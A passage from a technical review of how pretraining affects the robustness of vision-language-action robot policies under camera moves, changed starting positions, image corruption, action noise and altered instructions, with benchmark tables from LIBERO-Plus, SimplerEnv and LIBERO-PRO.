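Pretraining on robot data made no detectable difference in TBD-VLA when the arm started in a new position, but it made a very large difference in VLAFlow. The pretrained policies scored similarly, at 60.4% for TBD-VLA and 57.8% for VLAFlow with all weights trained. The gap was much larger between the versions without robot data, which scored 62.9% in TBD-VLA and 32.0% in VLAFlow.

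The most likely reason is that TBD-VLA receives the arm's state as an input and VLAFlow doesn't. Xia and colleagues built an input for it but left it off in these experiments, so VLAFlow has to infer the arm's position from camera images. LIBERO's demonstrations provide little training for this because they all start with the arm in much the same position. Large robot datasets show arms in many positions, so pretraining on them may teach VLAFlow to infer the information that TBD-VLA receives directly. MINERVA's results fit this explanation, since it receives the joint readings and solves about 60% of these variants without any pretraining.

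Other explanations are possible. VLAFlow's action head is new and has to learn everything about movement from robot demonstrations, whereas TBD-VLA produces its commands with the VLM. The training objective also matters, since learning to predict future video features raised VLAFlow's score from 32.0% to 48.7% without any robot data or joint readings. Neither group tested any of these explanations. The obvious experiment would be to rerun the VLAFlow comparison with the arm's state included.

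### Losses on SimplerEnv

Robot data doesn't always help. Xia and colleagues also fine-tuned the three copies for SimplerEnv, separately for each of its two robots.

| | No robot data | Robot data, all weights trained | Robot data, VLM frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 59.6 | 65.9 | 54.4 |
| Google robot, visual matching | 75.7 | 68.2 | 72.7 |
| Google robot, variant aggregation | 60.4 | 55.5 | 66.0 |

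On the Google robot, training all the weights on robot data lowered success by 7.5 points in the matched scenes and by 4.9 in the varied ones. Xia and colleagues call this negative transfer, which means that a pretrained policy does worse than the same policy without pretraining. These drops are further evidence against a general improvement in fit, since SimplerEnv has far more room for improvement than LIBERO.

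The copy with the frozen VLM lost 3 points in the matched scenes but gained 5.6 in the varied ones, so the gap between them shrank from 15 points to under 7. This is consistent with some invariance to backgrounds and lighting, although the differences are small and Xia and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each robot.

The WidowX result depends on the fine-tuning data. Pretraining all the weights raised the score by 6.3 points when the policy was fine-tuned on data from that arm alone, but lowered it by 7.5 points (from 63.0% to 55.5%) when Xia and colleagues fine-tuned on both robots' data together. They suggest that a policy with some prior training on many robots has more trouble adapting to two of them at once.

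Success in the joint setting also varied with the source of the robot data. It was 65.1% with the original Open X-Embodiment data, 62.2% with DROID alone and 59.7% with the augmented data. Pretraining on RoboCOIN alone, which uses two-armed robots, gave 40.4% on a single-armed robot, a loss of more than 22 points. The full mixture did almost 10 points worse than the original Open X-Embodiment data, so adding more hours of data doesn't reliably improve success.

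### Describing the motion in words

During pretraining, another VLAFlow policy learns to produce actions while its VLM learns to describe each chunk of them in text, such as "move forward 12 cm, move up 8 cm, close gripper." Xia and colleagues dropped the description task before fine-tuning. To check whether the descriptions had to match the actions, they trained a control with the descriptions shuffled within each batch, so the text was just as varied but usually described a different motion.

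| | Actions only | Correct descriptions | Shuffled descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, clean | 97.5 | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 68.8 | 72.3 | 65.8 |
| WidowX arm | 65.9 | 65.6 | 47.1 |
| Google robot, visual matching | 68.2 | 74.6 | 73.2 |
| Google robot, variant aggregation | 55.5 | 59.2 | 33.3 |

Shuffling the descriptions lowered the score on LIBERO-Plus by 6.5 points and barely changed it on clean LIBERO. Xia and colleagues conclude that the match between words and motion matters, and that an extra language task alone wouldn't give the same benefit. That seems right, but comparing correct descriptions with shuffled ones exaggerates the benefit. On LIBERO-Plus, the policy with shuffled descriptions did worse than the policy with none, so about half of the 6.5 points comes from the harm done by false descriptions. On the WidowX arm, correct descriptions were no better than none,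 so the whole difference comes from that harm.

How this pretraining is done can matter more than whether it is done. When Xia and colleagues stopped the action head's training signal from reaching the VLM, the success rate of the policy with correct descriptions fell from 72.3% to 45.8% on LIBERO-Plus. That is 14 points below the copy that had no robot data, even though the policy's success rate without perturbations was 96.3%.

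### Clean demonstrations, randomised tests

In the StarVLA-α comparison, web pretraining added little robustness on RoboTwin, where the fine-tuning data already included randomised scenes. In *Hi3R-VLA*, Chen, Pacaud and Schmid (2026) fine-tuned only on clean RoboTwin scenes, so any robustness to randomised scenes had to come from something other than the fine-tuning data. Their policy, which isn't a VLA in the usual sense, combines frozen image and text encoders with a network that processes 3D points from depth cameras, and has under 250 million trainable parameters.

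Pretraining on 35,238 DROID demonstrations (187 hours) raised success from 86.2% to 90.1% in clean scenes and from 33.4% to 50.5% in randomised ones. If we again assume a slope of one on the log-odds scale, the improvement in clean scenes would correspond to about 42% success in randomised scenes, which leaves roughly half of the 17-point gain unexplained. This supports the idea that pretraining and varied demonstrations partly substitute for each other. Pretraining helped even though DROID contains a single-armed robot in real rooms, while the RoboTwin robot is simulated and has two arms.

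Pretraining helped more when there was less fine-tuning data. On RoboCasa's household tasks, DROID pretraining added 18.6 points with five demonstrations per task and 6.5 points with fifty.

### Gains that shrink during fine-tuning

*PLaW-VLA* (2026) extends π0.5 with a module that predicts future video features. It compares the full policy with a copy that skips two extra pretraining stages, one on video and one on robot trajectories. Both copies start from π0.5's weights, which were already trained on a lot of robot data, so the experiment measures the value of adding more.

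After 30,000 steps of fine-tuning on LIBERO, the copy with the extra stages led by 11.9 points on LIBERO-Plus (72.7% against 60.8%). Removing only the robot stage lowered the score by 6.7 points. After 50,000 steps, the lead fell to 2.8 points, mostly because the other copy had improved. The gap in success without perturbations also narrowed, from 3.4 points to 1.0. Much of the early lead therefore came from learning the tasks sooner.

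At 50,000 steps, the extra stages still added about 9 points each on language and layout and 5 on starting state, but made no real difference on camera or background. Under sensor noise, the copy with the extra stages scored 53.3%, compared with 61.4% for the copy without them. VLAFlow's noise score fell by a similar amount in the pair that predicts video features, and both designs take those features from the same video model, V-JEPA 2. That may be a coincidence, but it would be worth testing whether V-JEPA 2 is responsible.

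The robot stage in *PLaW-VLA* includes LIBERO-90, a set of ninety other LIBERO tasks. It is a small part of the mixture, but it exposes the pretrained copy to the benchmark's simulated arm and graphics. Some of the remaining 2.8 points may come from this exposure.

### Pretraining without images

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tried removing the images from robot-data pretraining, because a policy that sees images can learn to ignore the instructions. They cut 9,560 DROID demonstrations into short movements, labelled each with an instruction, such as to lower or turn an object, and kept the 33,116 segments that passed a human check. They then trained a policy with a 1-billion-parameter VLM to produce each movement from only the instruction and the arm's state. For comparison, they pretrained a second copy on the same segments with images, and a third on both versions.

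After fine-tuning on a real arm, the researchers added random noise to the camera images in two tasks, pressing a button and placing a drink. Each score below is an average across both tasks, covering 40 trials in total.

| Robot-data pretraining | Clean images | Noisy images | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 27.5 | 55% |
| With images | 52.5 | 42.5 | 81% |
| Without images | 90.0 | 67.5 | 75% |
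| Both versions | 82.5 | 70.0 | 85% |

The policy pretrained without images succeeded much more often under noise than the one pretrained with them, but it was also far ahead with clean images and kept a slightly smaller share of its success under noise. A better fit to the tasks would produce roughly this pattern, so the result doesn't show that the policy became less sensitive to noise. With so few trials, chance could easily explain the differences in retention among the three pretrained copies. The evidence is stronger for Lin, Du and colleagues' claim that robot data can be useful without the images.

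### Increasing image corruption

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with different kinds of pretraining under increasingly severe image corruptions, such as blur and noise. The scores below are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

| Policy | Pretraining | Clean | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Web and robot data | 69.8 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 10.2 |
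| OpenVLA-OFT | Web and robot data | 95.6 | 86.0 | 74.9 | 58.9 |
| π0.5 | Web and robot data, trained together | 96.8 | 87.2 | 78.9 | 62.7 |
| VLA-Adapter | Web data only | 96.2 | 76.9 | 58.3 | 40.3 |
| StableVLA | Web data only | 96.7 | 89.1 | 80.8 | 67.4 |

VLA-Adapter, which has no robot-data pretraining, matches OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on clean images but falls about 20 points behind them at the highest perturbation severity. StableVLA weakens the case that robot data explains this gap, because it also has no robot-data pretraining and does better than both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

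StableVLA is VLA-Adapter with a different module connecting the image encoder to the language model. The new module has fewer than 10 million parameters. It compares the channels of the image features with one another and suppresses those that look like noise. This change adds 27 points at the highest severity, though Fu and colleagues also adjusted one training setting to suit different tasks, which may have helped somewhat. Even so, a 20-point gap between two VLAs under blur or noise is weak evidence about their pretraining unless they share an architecture.

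### One policy of each kind

The table below shows LIBERO-Plus results for three levels of pretraining. The policy with no pretraining is MINERVA's 4.89-million-parameter network, and the two with a pretrained VLM are copies of VLAFlow. Because MINERVA and VLAFlow have different architectures, only the difference between the two VLAFlow rows isolates the effect of one stage of pretraining.

| Pretraining | Clean | Light | Background | Camera | Starting state | Noise | Layout | Language |
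|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MINERVA) | 97.2 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 34.6 | 63.5 | 73.8 | 78.7 | – |
| VLM only (VLAFlow) | 97.0 | 88.0 | 94.4 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 58.3 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| VLM and robot data (VLAFlow, all weights trained) | 97.5 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 42.0 | 57.8 | 57.4 | 86.7 | 75.4 |

The language cell for MINERVA is empty because it receives a task number and no words.

The VLM-only policy succeeds much more often than MINERVA under light and background changes, and adding robot data changes its success rate very little. On camera, starting state and layout, the VLM-only policy does worse than MINERVA, and robot data makes up most or all of the difference. But the VLM-only results would be very different with another policy. StarVLA-α, which also has no robot-data pretraining, beats the VLAFlow copy with robot data on every axis in the table except layout and language, for which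 the comparison with MINERVA gave no StarVLA-α score. Comparing StarVLA-α with that copy would suggest that robot data makes policies less robust, although VLAFlow's matched copies show a gain of nine points.

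## Changes of camera and of the arm's starting position

Web-pretrained policies have a large advantage under new lighting and backgrounds, but little or none when the camera moves or the arm starts in a different position. Moving the camera changes how the image relates to the correct motion, and changing the starting position changes the motion itself, so recognising the scene is not enough to choose the right motion.

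The difference appears even when the policy succeeds. Higham and colleagues measured jerk, the rate at which the hand's acceleration changes, in π0.5's successful runs on the Spatial suite. Compared with clean scenes, the 95th percentile of jerk was 48.7% higher when the camera had moved, 21.5% higher when the arm started in a different position, and 3.9% lower in new lighting.

### A worked example

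Suppose a fixed camera looks at the centre of a table, and someone swings it θ = 15° around the vertical axis through that centre. An object stands r = 20 cm from the centre, on the camera's side. Swinging the camera one way gives the same picture as leaving it in place and turning the table, with everything on it, the other way. The object therefore appears where the old camera would have shown an object displaced by

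d = 2r sin(θ/2) = 2 × 20 cm × sin 7.5° ≈ 5.2 cm.

Nearly all of this displacement is sideways. It is roughly 12 pixels in an image that is 224 pixels wide and spans about a metre of table.

A policy that always maps a given image position to the same table position will miss by the full 5.2 cm. The gripper on LIBERO's simulated arm opens about 8 cm, so the fingers miss even a very thin object once the error passes 4 cm, which happens here when the camera swings more than 11.5°. The error is only 1.7 cm at 5° but reaches 24 cm at 75°, the widest swing in LIBERO-Plus.

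Turning the camera in place does the least harm of the three camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. This suggests that real policies don't rely only on absolute image position, because such turns should badly damage a policy that did. If a camera one metre away turns 5° in place, the whole picture shifts by 100 cm × tan 5° ≈ 8.7 cm, more than in the example. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on the usual LIBERO camera with the wrist image masked. The policy succeeded 45.7% of the time when the camera turned in place, 13.2% when it swung around the scene and 1.1% when it moved back.

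Turning the camera in place moves everything in the picture together, so the object keeps roughly the same position relative to the gripper. The other two changes distort those relative positions, which the policy probably relies on at least in part. However, the perturbations also differ in size, since the turns stop at 10°.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, describe the problem as a hidden variable. A VLA's images are in the camera's coordinates, but its commands are usually in the coordinates of the robot's base. If Δp_c is the required movement as seen from the camera, the command has to be

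Δp_b = R Δp_c,

where R is the rotation between the two coordinate systems. The policy does not receive R. If the camera never moves during training, R is a constant that the network can absorb into its weights, and the constant is wrong as soon as the camera moves. When Li and colleagues trained π0 on a single viewpoint in the simulated benchmark RLBench, a 15° rotation cut its success from 65.3% to 6.3%.

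A network could in principle infer R from the image. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) points out that if the robot always stands in the same place relative to the table and floor, those surfaces reveal where the camera is. LIBERO's scenes contain such cues, but training on demonstrations from one fixed camera doesn't require the network to use them.

Li and colleagues built CamVLA, a policy that must estimate R. It outputs R and the movement in camera coordinates separately, then multiplies them. They trained it on five camera positions, then tested it on a real arm with three test cameras, each rotated by up to 15°.

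| | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |

CamVLA raised π0's success rate at every angle, but it multiplied the odds of success by about the same factor, 2.2, at 0° and at 15°. By that measure, it improved π0's performance overall without adding effective robustness to the rotation. This suggests that estimating R from an unfamiliar view is hard, even for a network built to do it. The result doesn't refute the geometric account, because a policy trained on five cameras has to work out R even at 0°.

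### What captions teach about viewpoint

The caption "a bowl on a table" stays true if the lighting, background or camera position changes, so training on captions rewards features that identify the bowl despite these changes. Such features are most of what a robot needs under new lighting, because the bowl is still in the same place in the image. After a camera move, the robot also needs to know where the bowl is relative to its own base, which captions almost never describe.

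Some web data includes locations, such as the object positions in π0.5's training mixture, but these are positions within the image, and relying on them misleads a policy once the camera has moved. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) similarly argues that VLAs tend to overfit to the training viewpoints because they work from flat images without information about the camera's pose.

If this is right, a policy with plenty of web pretraining should still fail when its camera moves. Shi, Wang and colleagues tested this on a real WidowX arm in *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026). They compared NORA, a VLA pretrained on about a million robot episodes, with their own policy, TAP. Both are built on 3-billion-parameter versions of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL.

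Before seeing any demonstrations, TAP trained on 30 hours of the robot moving at random and bumping into things. It had to predict the action that led from one image to the next, an objective called inverse dynamics. This teaches how motion in the image corresponds to motion of the arm, which captions don't teach. All the policies then trained on 200 demonstrations per task, including a baseline that had TAP's architecture but hadn't trained on the random movement. Shi and colleagues call this baseline "from scratch", though they don't say that its VLM started from random weights.

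| | Carrot: baseline | Carrot: TAP | Carrot: NORA | Pumpkin: baseline | Pumpkin: TAP | Pumpkin: NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 20 | 40 | 65 | 55 | 75 | 85 |
| New starting position | 20 | 30 | 65 | 45 | 75 | 80 |
| Extra objects | 5 | 30 | 40 | 5 | 65 | 60 |
| New tablecloth | 0 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 65 | 55 |
| Moved camera | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

Each cell is the percentage of 20 trials in which the robot put a carrot on a plate or pushed a pumpkin to the left. With the camera moved, NORA failed all 40 trials, although it did best under training conditions. The main text calls the camera shifts significant, but the appendix calls them minor, which would make NORA's failure more striking.

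TAP's 15% and 25% are three and five successes out of 20. Across both tasks, eight successes out of 40 compared with none is unlikely to be chance. A better fit to the training conditions can't explain TAP's lead over NORA, because NORA fitted them better. The result supports the idea that a policy needs to learn how pictures relate to movement. But TAP still lost about two thirds of its successes, and Shi and colleagues don't report varying the camera during the random play, so it isn't clear why the play helped with new viewpoints.

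### One backbone, two camera scores

π0 and π0-FAST start from the same VLM, PaliGemma, but produce actions differently. Instead of using flow matching, π0-FAST compresses each chunk of actions into a short string of tokens, which the VLM outputs as if they were words. On the LIBERO-Plus camera axis, Fei and colleagues measured 13.8% for π0 and 65.1% for π0-FAST, even though π0 had the higher clean success (94.2% against 85.5%).

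The gap may come from a faulty first test of π0. When Zhang and colleagues retested it, π0 scored 61.0%, which narrows the gap to four points. If the first score is right, policies with the same web pretraining can differ greatly in how well they tolerate a moved camera, for reasons other than their shared VLM. Either way, the results don't show that web pretraining caused π0-FAST's high score.

The leftover tags in LIBERO-Plus instructions may also affect scores under these changes. According to *Flex-π* (2026), the tags include identifiers for the camera viewpoint and the arm's starting state. Nobody has published how many points each policy loses because of them.

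### How much of the camera score comes from the wrist camera

The LIBERO-Plus camera perturbation does not change the wrist camera, so a policy can score well on it without tolerating any change of viewpoint. Three policies have scores both with and without a wrist view.

| | Clean, with wrist view | Moved camera, with wrist view | Clean, without | Moved camera, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 95.3 | 10.4 |
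| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 26.0 |

One half of the π0.5 row comes from Zhang and colleagues' test and the other from the masked version that Huang and colleagues trained, so the two halves also differ in fine-tuning. Cosmos Policy is a world-action model, a policy built on a video generator. Its scores come from *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by largely the same team.

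Without the wrist view, each policy loses two to six points in clean scenes but 46 to 59 points when the camera moves. Roughly two thirds to four fifths of the apparent robustness to camera changes disappears. When MINERVA scores below a VLA on camera changes, the gap may therefore mostly reflect how well each policy uses the unperturbed wrist camera.

Fei and colleagues found further evidence for this when they replaced the third-person image with a black frame at test time and left the wrist image intact. Three VLAs still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. Their success rates fell to nearly zero when both images were black.

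Huang and colleagues ran this test on scenes where the camera had already moved, with 1,200 episodes per condition. Cosmos Policy solved 80.5% of episodes with both views, 66.6% with the fixed camera blacked out and 0.2% with the wrist camera blacked out. They report that a public version of π0.5 solved 100% without the fixed camera and 0% without the wrist camera. They rightly base their argument on the episodes without the fixed camera. Success there proves that the policy didn't need that camera, whereas the failures without the wrist camera may have occurred only because the network was never trained on black images.

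Cosmos Policy still relies partly on the fixed camera. Blacking it out lowered the policy's overall score by 14 points, with a large drop on the Goal suite and a small gain on Spatial.

Moving the camera that the policy depends on is a better test of tolerance for new viewpoints. In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) shifted the wrist camera on its mount and left the fixed camera in place. They ran 560 LIBERO episodes at each shift size and also tilted the wrist camera slightly in half of them.

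| Wrist camera shift | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 92.1 |
| 2 cm, tilt up to 3° | 90.5 | 86.1 |
| 4 cm, tilt up to 6° | 20.9 | 26.1 |
| 6 cm, tilt up to 9° | 6.1 | 11.8 |

The sharp drop in success between camera shifts of 2 and 4 cm is about what we would expect from the geometry. If a policy has learned to bring the object to a certain spot in the wrist camera's image, moving the camera 4 cm to one side makes the gripper miss by about 4 cm, half the width of its opening. In Lee and colleagues' tests on a real arm, π0.5 approached the object but failed to centre it between the fingers. Its success rate fell from 78% to an average of 36.7% over nine shifted camera mounts.

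Moving one camera by 4 cm cuts π0.5's success rate by three quarters, despite its large-scale pretraining. Its score of 75.4% on the LIBERO-Plus camera axis is therefore poor evidence that pretraining made it invariant to viewpoint.

### Robot data from many cameras

A defender of pretraining could accept all this and argue that robot data recorded by many cameras would supply the missing robustness. TBD-VLA's camera score rose by 58 points after robot-data pretraining, which supports this argument. So does the experiment in which Huang and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning data.

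They reset the simulator to states from the original LIBERO demonstrations and rendered each state from both the usual camera position and a moved one. This gave 338,575 pairs of images, with the same correct action for both images in a pair. With the wrist view still masked, fine-tuning π0.5 on the pairs raised its score on the camera axis from 16.8% to 79.8%. Clean success barely changed (91.1% to 93.6%), so a better fit to the training scenes can't explain the gain.

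Penalizing differences between the network's outputs for the two views raised the score further, to 87.2%. The penalty is λ‖v_p − v_0‖², where v_0 and v_p are the flow-matching outputs for the usual and the moved camera. Applying the penalty to images of unrelated states lowered the score to 25.8%. The benefit therefore depends on the network learning that both images show the same state.

So varying the cameras in the fine-tuning data clearly makes policies more robust to camera changes, but varying them in pretraining helps less reliably. π0.5's pretraining must have included many viewpoints, yet the model scored only 16.8% after fine-tuning with one fixed camera. Fine-tuning may have erased what it had learned, or masking the wrist view may have made the pretraining harder to use. TBD-VLA still tolerated camera changes in simulation, but it failed completely on one of three real tasks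 when the camera moved.

The training viewpoints also have to be close together. In their RLBench tests, Li and colleagues trained π0 on 13 viewpoints spaced 15° apart and tested it on viewpoints in between. π0 averaged only 33.2% success, even though every test camera was within 5° of a training camera. Huang and colleagues used far more camera positions in their Cosmos Policy experiments, and they found no drop in performance at angles inside a gap they had left in the training range. With neither the wrist view nor the penalty, the policy solved 84.0% of tasks at sideways angles it had trained on and 86.3% in the gap.

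The same policy succeeded 63.8% of the time at angles over 62°, which were beyond its trained range. The penalty raised this to 76.0%, and a second training run showed a similar gain. The effect varied by suite, with success rising by 41 points on Spatial and falling by 12 on Object. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026), every policy trained on randomised cameras also did worse from unseen elevated and oblique angles.

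*Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) compares policies trained on one camera view and on five, with 25 demonstrations of a task. The five-view policy succeeded between 66% and 77% of the time from each of three cameras. The single-view policy succeeded 54% of the time from the camera it was trained on and at most 7% from the other two.

The reply is therefore right about where tolerance for a moved camera comes from. But it doesn't support the claim that pretraining in general provides this tolerance, because most of the measured benefit seems to come from training data that covers the tested viewpoints, and the clearest gains came from fine-tuning.

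### An unfamiliar starting position

LIBERO-Plus changes the initial joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians. If the base joint alone turned by 0.5 radians, a hand half a metre away would start about 25 cm to one side. None of LIBERO's demonstrations reaches the object from there. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) notes that such a change affects both the joint readings and the arm's appearance in the image, which are both inputs to the network.

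Imitation learning is fragile when the arm starts in an unfamiliar position. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar states, and a mistake at step t can spoil all the remaining T − t steps, then the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about εT²/2. *SkipVLA* (2026) cites a bound of this form, O(εT²), to explain why small errors on the way to an object lead to failed grasps. An arm that starts outside the demonstrations is in an unfamiliar state from step zero, so a low ε in familiar states offers no protection. To address this, SkipVLA uses a conventional motion planner to bring the hand to a familiar position above the object before the VLA takes over.

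*Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which a robot joint locked for a set number of steps and then worked normally again. The longer the fault lasted, the less often the policy completed the task afterwards. The arm was fully functional by then, so the unfamiliar position it was left in was enough to cause failures.

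A wrist camera doesn't help when the arm's starting position changes, although it does when the fixed camera moves. With changed starting positions, Fei and colleagues measured a success rate of 31.9% for OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist view and 38.7% without one. That makes sense, because a displaced hand gives its camera an unfamiliar view.

How a policy represents actions may matter more. X-VLA scores 89.7% when the arm's starting position changes, the highest of the VLAs in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but only 23.4% when the camera moves. According to *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that perturbs the robot's hardware setup, X-VLA outputs absolute hand positions, so the command to move to the point above the bowl is the same wherever the hand starts. LIBERO's demonstrations record displacements, such as "move 10 cm left", and policies that imitate them directly have to find a new sequence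 for each new starting position. Absolute positions don't help when the camera moves, because the policy still has to locate the bowl from the new view.

X-VLA also relies on its readings of the arm's state. When *LIBERO-RIG* corrupted them by 5 cm and 8°, X-VLA's success rate fell by about 20 points. OpenVLA-OFT still solved 96.0% of Spatial episodes with equally false readings, so it seems to rely on them little. Giving a policy the arm's state may therefore help with new starting positions only if the policy learns to use it, which refines the explanation for the disagreement between TBD-VLA and VLAFlow. Nobody has tested this by changing only the action format or the state input of a single VLA.

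New starting positions are also harder to add to the training data than new cameras. Fei and colleagues created extra training data by replaying recorded actions, which works when only the camera or lighting changes. From a different starting position, the same actions would usually miss the object, and the dataset contains no examples with new starting positions. Fine-tuning on this dataset raised OpenVLA-OFT's starting-state score only from 21.7% to 30.3%, a much smaller gain than for camera changes.

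In Shi and colleagues' real-robot test, NORA lost at most five points when the arm started from a different position. All three policies, including the baseline without random play, tolerated the change about equally well, so this apparent counterexample may only reflect small displacements. The paper doesn't give their size.

### Noise in the robot's movements

If displacement from familiar states is the problem, disturbing the arm during a task should also be very damaging. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) includes such disturbances among the 17 perturbations it applies to VLAs on LIBERO. The perturbations fall into four groups, affecting the robot's actions, observations, environment and instructions. The table averages the results for π0, which scored 96.0% without perturbations.

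| Group | π0 | π0 with BYOVLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (5 perturbations) | 44.5 | 43.6 | 53.3 |
| Observations (6) | 62.6 | 66.6 | 90.0 |
| Environment (3) | 74.8 | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Instructions (3) | 80.9 | 81.8 | 88.5 |

Action noise was the most damaging group of perturbations. Random noise of 2.5% of the maximum command cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% π0 failed completely. Guo and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors, as they do the effect of unfamiliar starting positions. The ranking partly reflects how strong they made each perturbation, though, and the worst single result, a 20.8% success rate, came from dead pixels in the image.

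The results in the environment group support the explanation better than the overall ranking does. π0 scored 94.3% under new lighting and 93.1% with irrelevant objects, but only 37.1% when an external force pushed the arm.

BYOVLA is a defence against visual distraction. It finds irrelevant regions of the image that affect the policy's output and paints over them. It raised success under disturbed observations by 4.0 points on average, mostly through a gain of 22 points on dead pixels. It gave no measurable benefit against other kinds of disturbance, which is unsurprising because it edits only images. It raised success by about four points on rotated images but lowered it by about four on shifted ones. Rotations and shifts of a flat image are also much easier to undo than a real change of viewpoint.

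Guo and colleagues developed RobustVLA by further fine-tuning π0 on disturbed inputs and on the action noise that most increases the model's training error. This raised success to 94.4% on rotated images and 92.7% on shifted ones. The gain under action noise was much smaller, and when an external force pushed the arm, success rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%.

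## Following the instruction or recalling the training scene

Web pretraining should help most with language, because a VLM has seen vastly more sentences than any robot dataset contains. The LIBERO-Plus test with reworded instructions seems to support this, although a policy that ignores its instruction would also pass it. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeds 79.5% of the time and π0.5 85.6%. Across the ten VLAs that Fei and colleagues analysed, only one other kind of change did less damage on average. A better test is to change what the instruction asks for, or move the target, and see whether the arm does something different. In such tests, VLAs usually carry on with a motion from their training data. π0.5 does better than most, but it still fails more often than it succeeds.

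### Rewording, deleting and replacing the instruction

The averages hide large differences between the LIBERO suites. These are success rates on the reworded variants of each suite:

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.5 | 99.0 | 53.2 | 87.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 92.7 | 98.5 | 47.6 | 88.3 |
| UniVLA | 83.9 | 86.9 | 45.6 | 64.2 |
| π0 | 58.8 | 70.0 | 39.3 | 68.4 |

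All ten Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. OpenVLA-OFT averages 97.1% on clean LIBERO, so it must score at least 88% on every suite. Rewording the instructions therefore lowers its Goal score by at least 35 points. It lowers the score almost not at all on Object, where the scene largely identifies the task. Some of the Goal rewrites may be too vague. Fine-tuning on the LIBERO-Plus training data, which includes newly worded instructions, raised the all-suites version's score only from 47.6% to 55.1%.

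Fei and colleagues then deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success on Object hardly changed, and they report a significant loss only on Long. This is puzzling because a policy without an instruction has no way to choose among the ten Goal tasks, so its success on Goal should also have fallen.

They also changed the target in the Object suite to another item already in the scene, updating both the instruction and the simulator's success check. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the arm performed the old task. When asked for the butter, for example, it picked up the alphabet soup.

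The layout axis shows a similar split. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene barely affected π0, π0-FAST, UniVLA and two other VLAs, but moving the target greatly reduced their performance. MINERVA's larger network shows the same pattern. Resistance to distractors is therefore poor evidence that a policy recognises its target, because a policy that reaches for a remembered place will also ignore distractors.

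### Choosing a known task by number

MINERVA shows that a policy needs little information from the instruction to succeed on LIBERO. Rotating the task numbers given to its 0.99-million-parameter network within each suite cut success from 96.75% to 6.5%, without any change to the network's weights. Sendai and colleagues also gave every task the number of the first task in its suite. If the number alone determines what the arm does, only one task in ten should succeed, and the network scored 10.0% on Spatial, 10.0% on Goal and 8.8% on Long. On Object, its success rate stayed between 22% and 36% across the two tests, presumably because the scenes there look different enough to identify some tasks.

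So standard LIBERO only requires a policy to select one of 40 known tasks, and a table with 40 entries can do that as well as a language model. A policy can even use the scene to distinguish tasks that share a number. LIBERO's larger set of 90 tasks has only 74 distinct instructions, and Sendai and colleagues assigned one number to each instruction when they trained on it. The policy still succeeded 93.6% of the time on tasks that shared a number, compared with 95.1% on the rest.

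### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO in 2025 to test whether policies understand a task or only recall their training. It varies five things: the objects' colour, texture or size; their positions; the wording of the instruction; the task's target or goal; and the environment, such as the background. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, and reported that success rates fell from above 90% to 0% when objects moved or the task changed. In some trials, the arm tried to grasp a bottle of salad dressing where it used to stand, or fetched the bottle as usual even when the instruction was a string of random letters.

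Some of the published scores are invalid because of a bug. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released code read the instruction from a file name that never changed, so the policy received the original instruction in both the wording and task tests. The scores on reworded instructions were therefore scores on the original wording. In the task tests, the simulator checked for the new goal, so a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed most of them. The maintainers have acknowledged the bug, which doesn't affect the position tests because they keep the original instruction.

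Chen and colleagues reran the tests with the correct instructions, using 500 episodes for each cell below. GR00T-N1.7 is another large VLA.

| | Clean | Reworded | New object appearance | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| π0.5, Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| π0.5, Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
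| π0.5, Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Spatial | 93.6 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 1.2 | 51.4 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Object | 95.6 | 97.6 | 86.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7, Goal | 94.2 | 93.8 | 76.0 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
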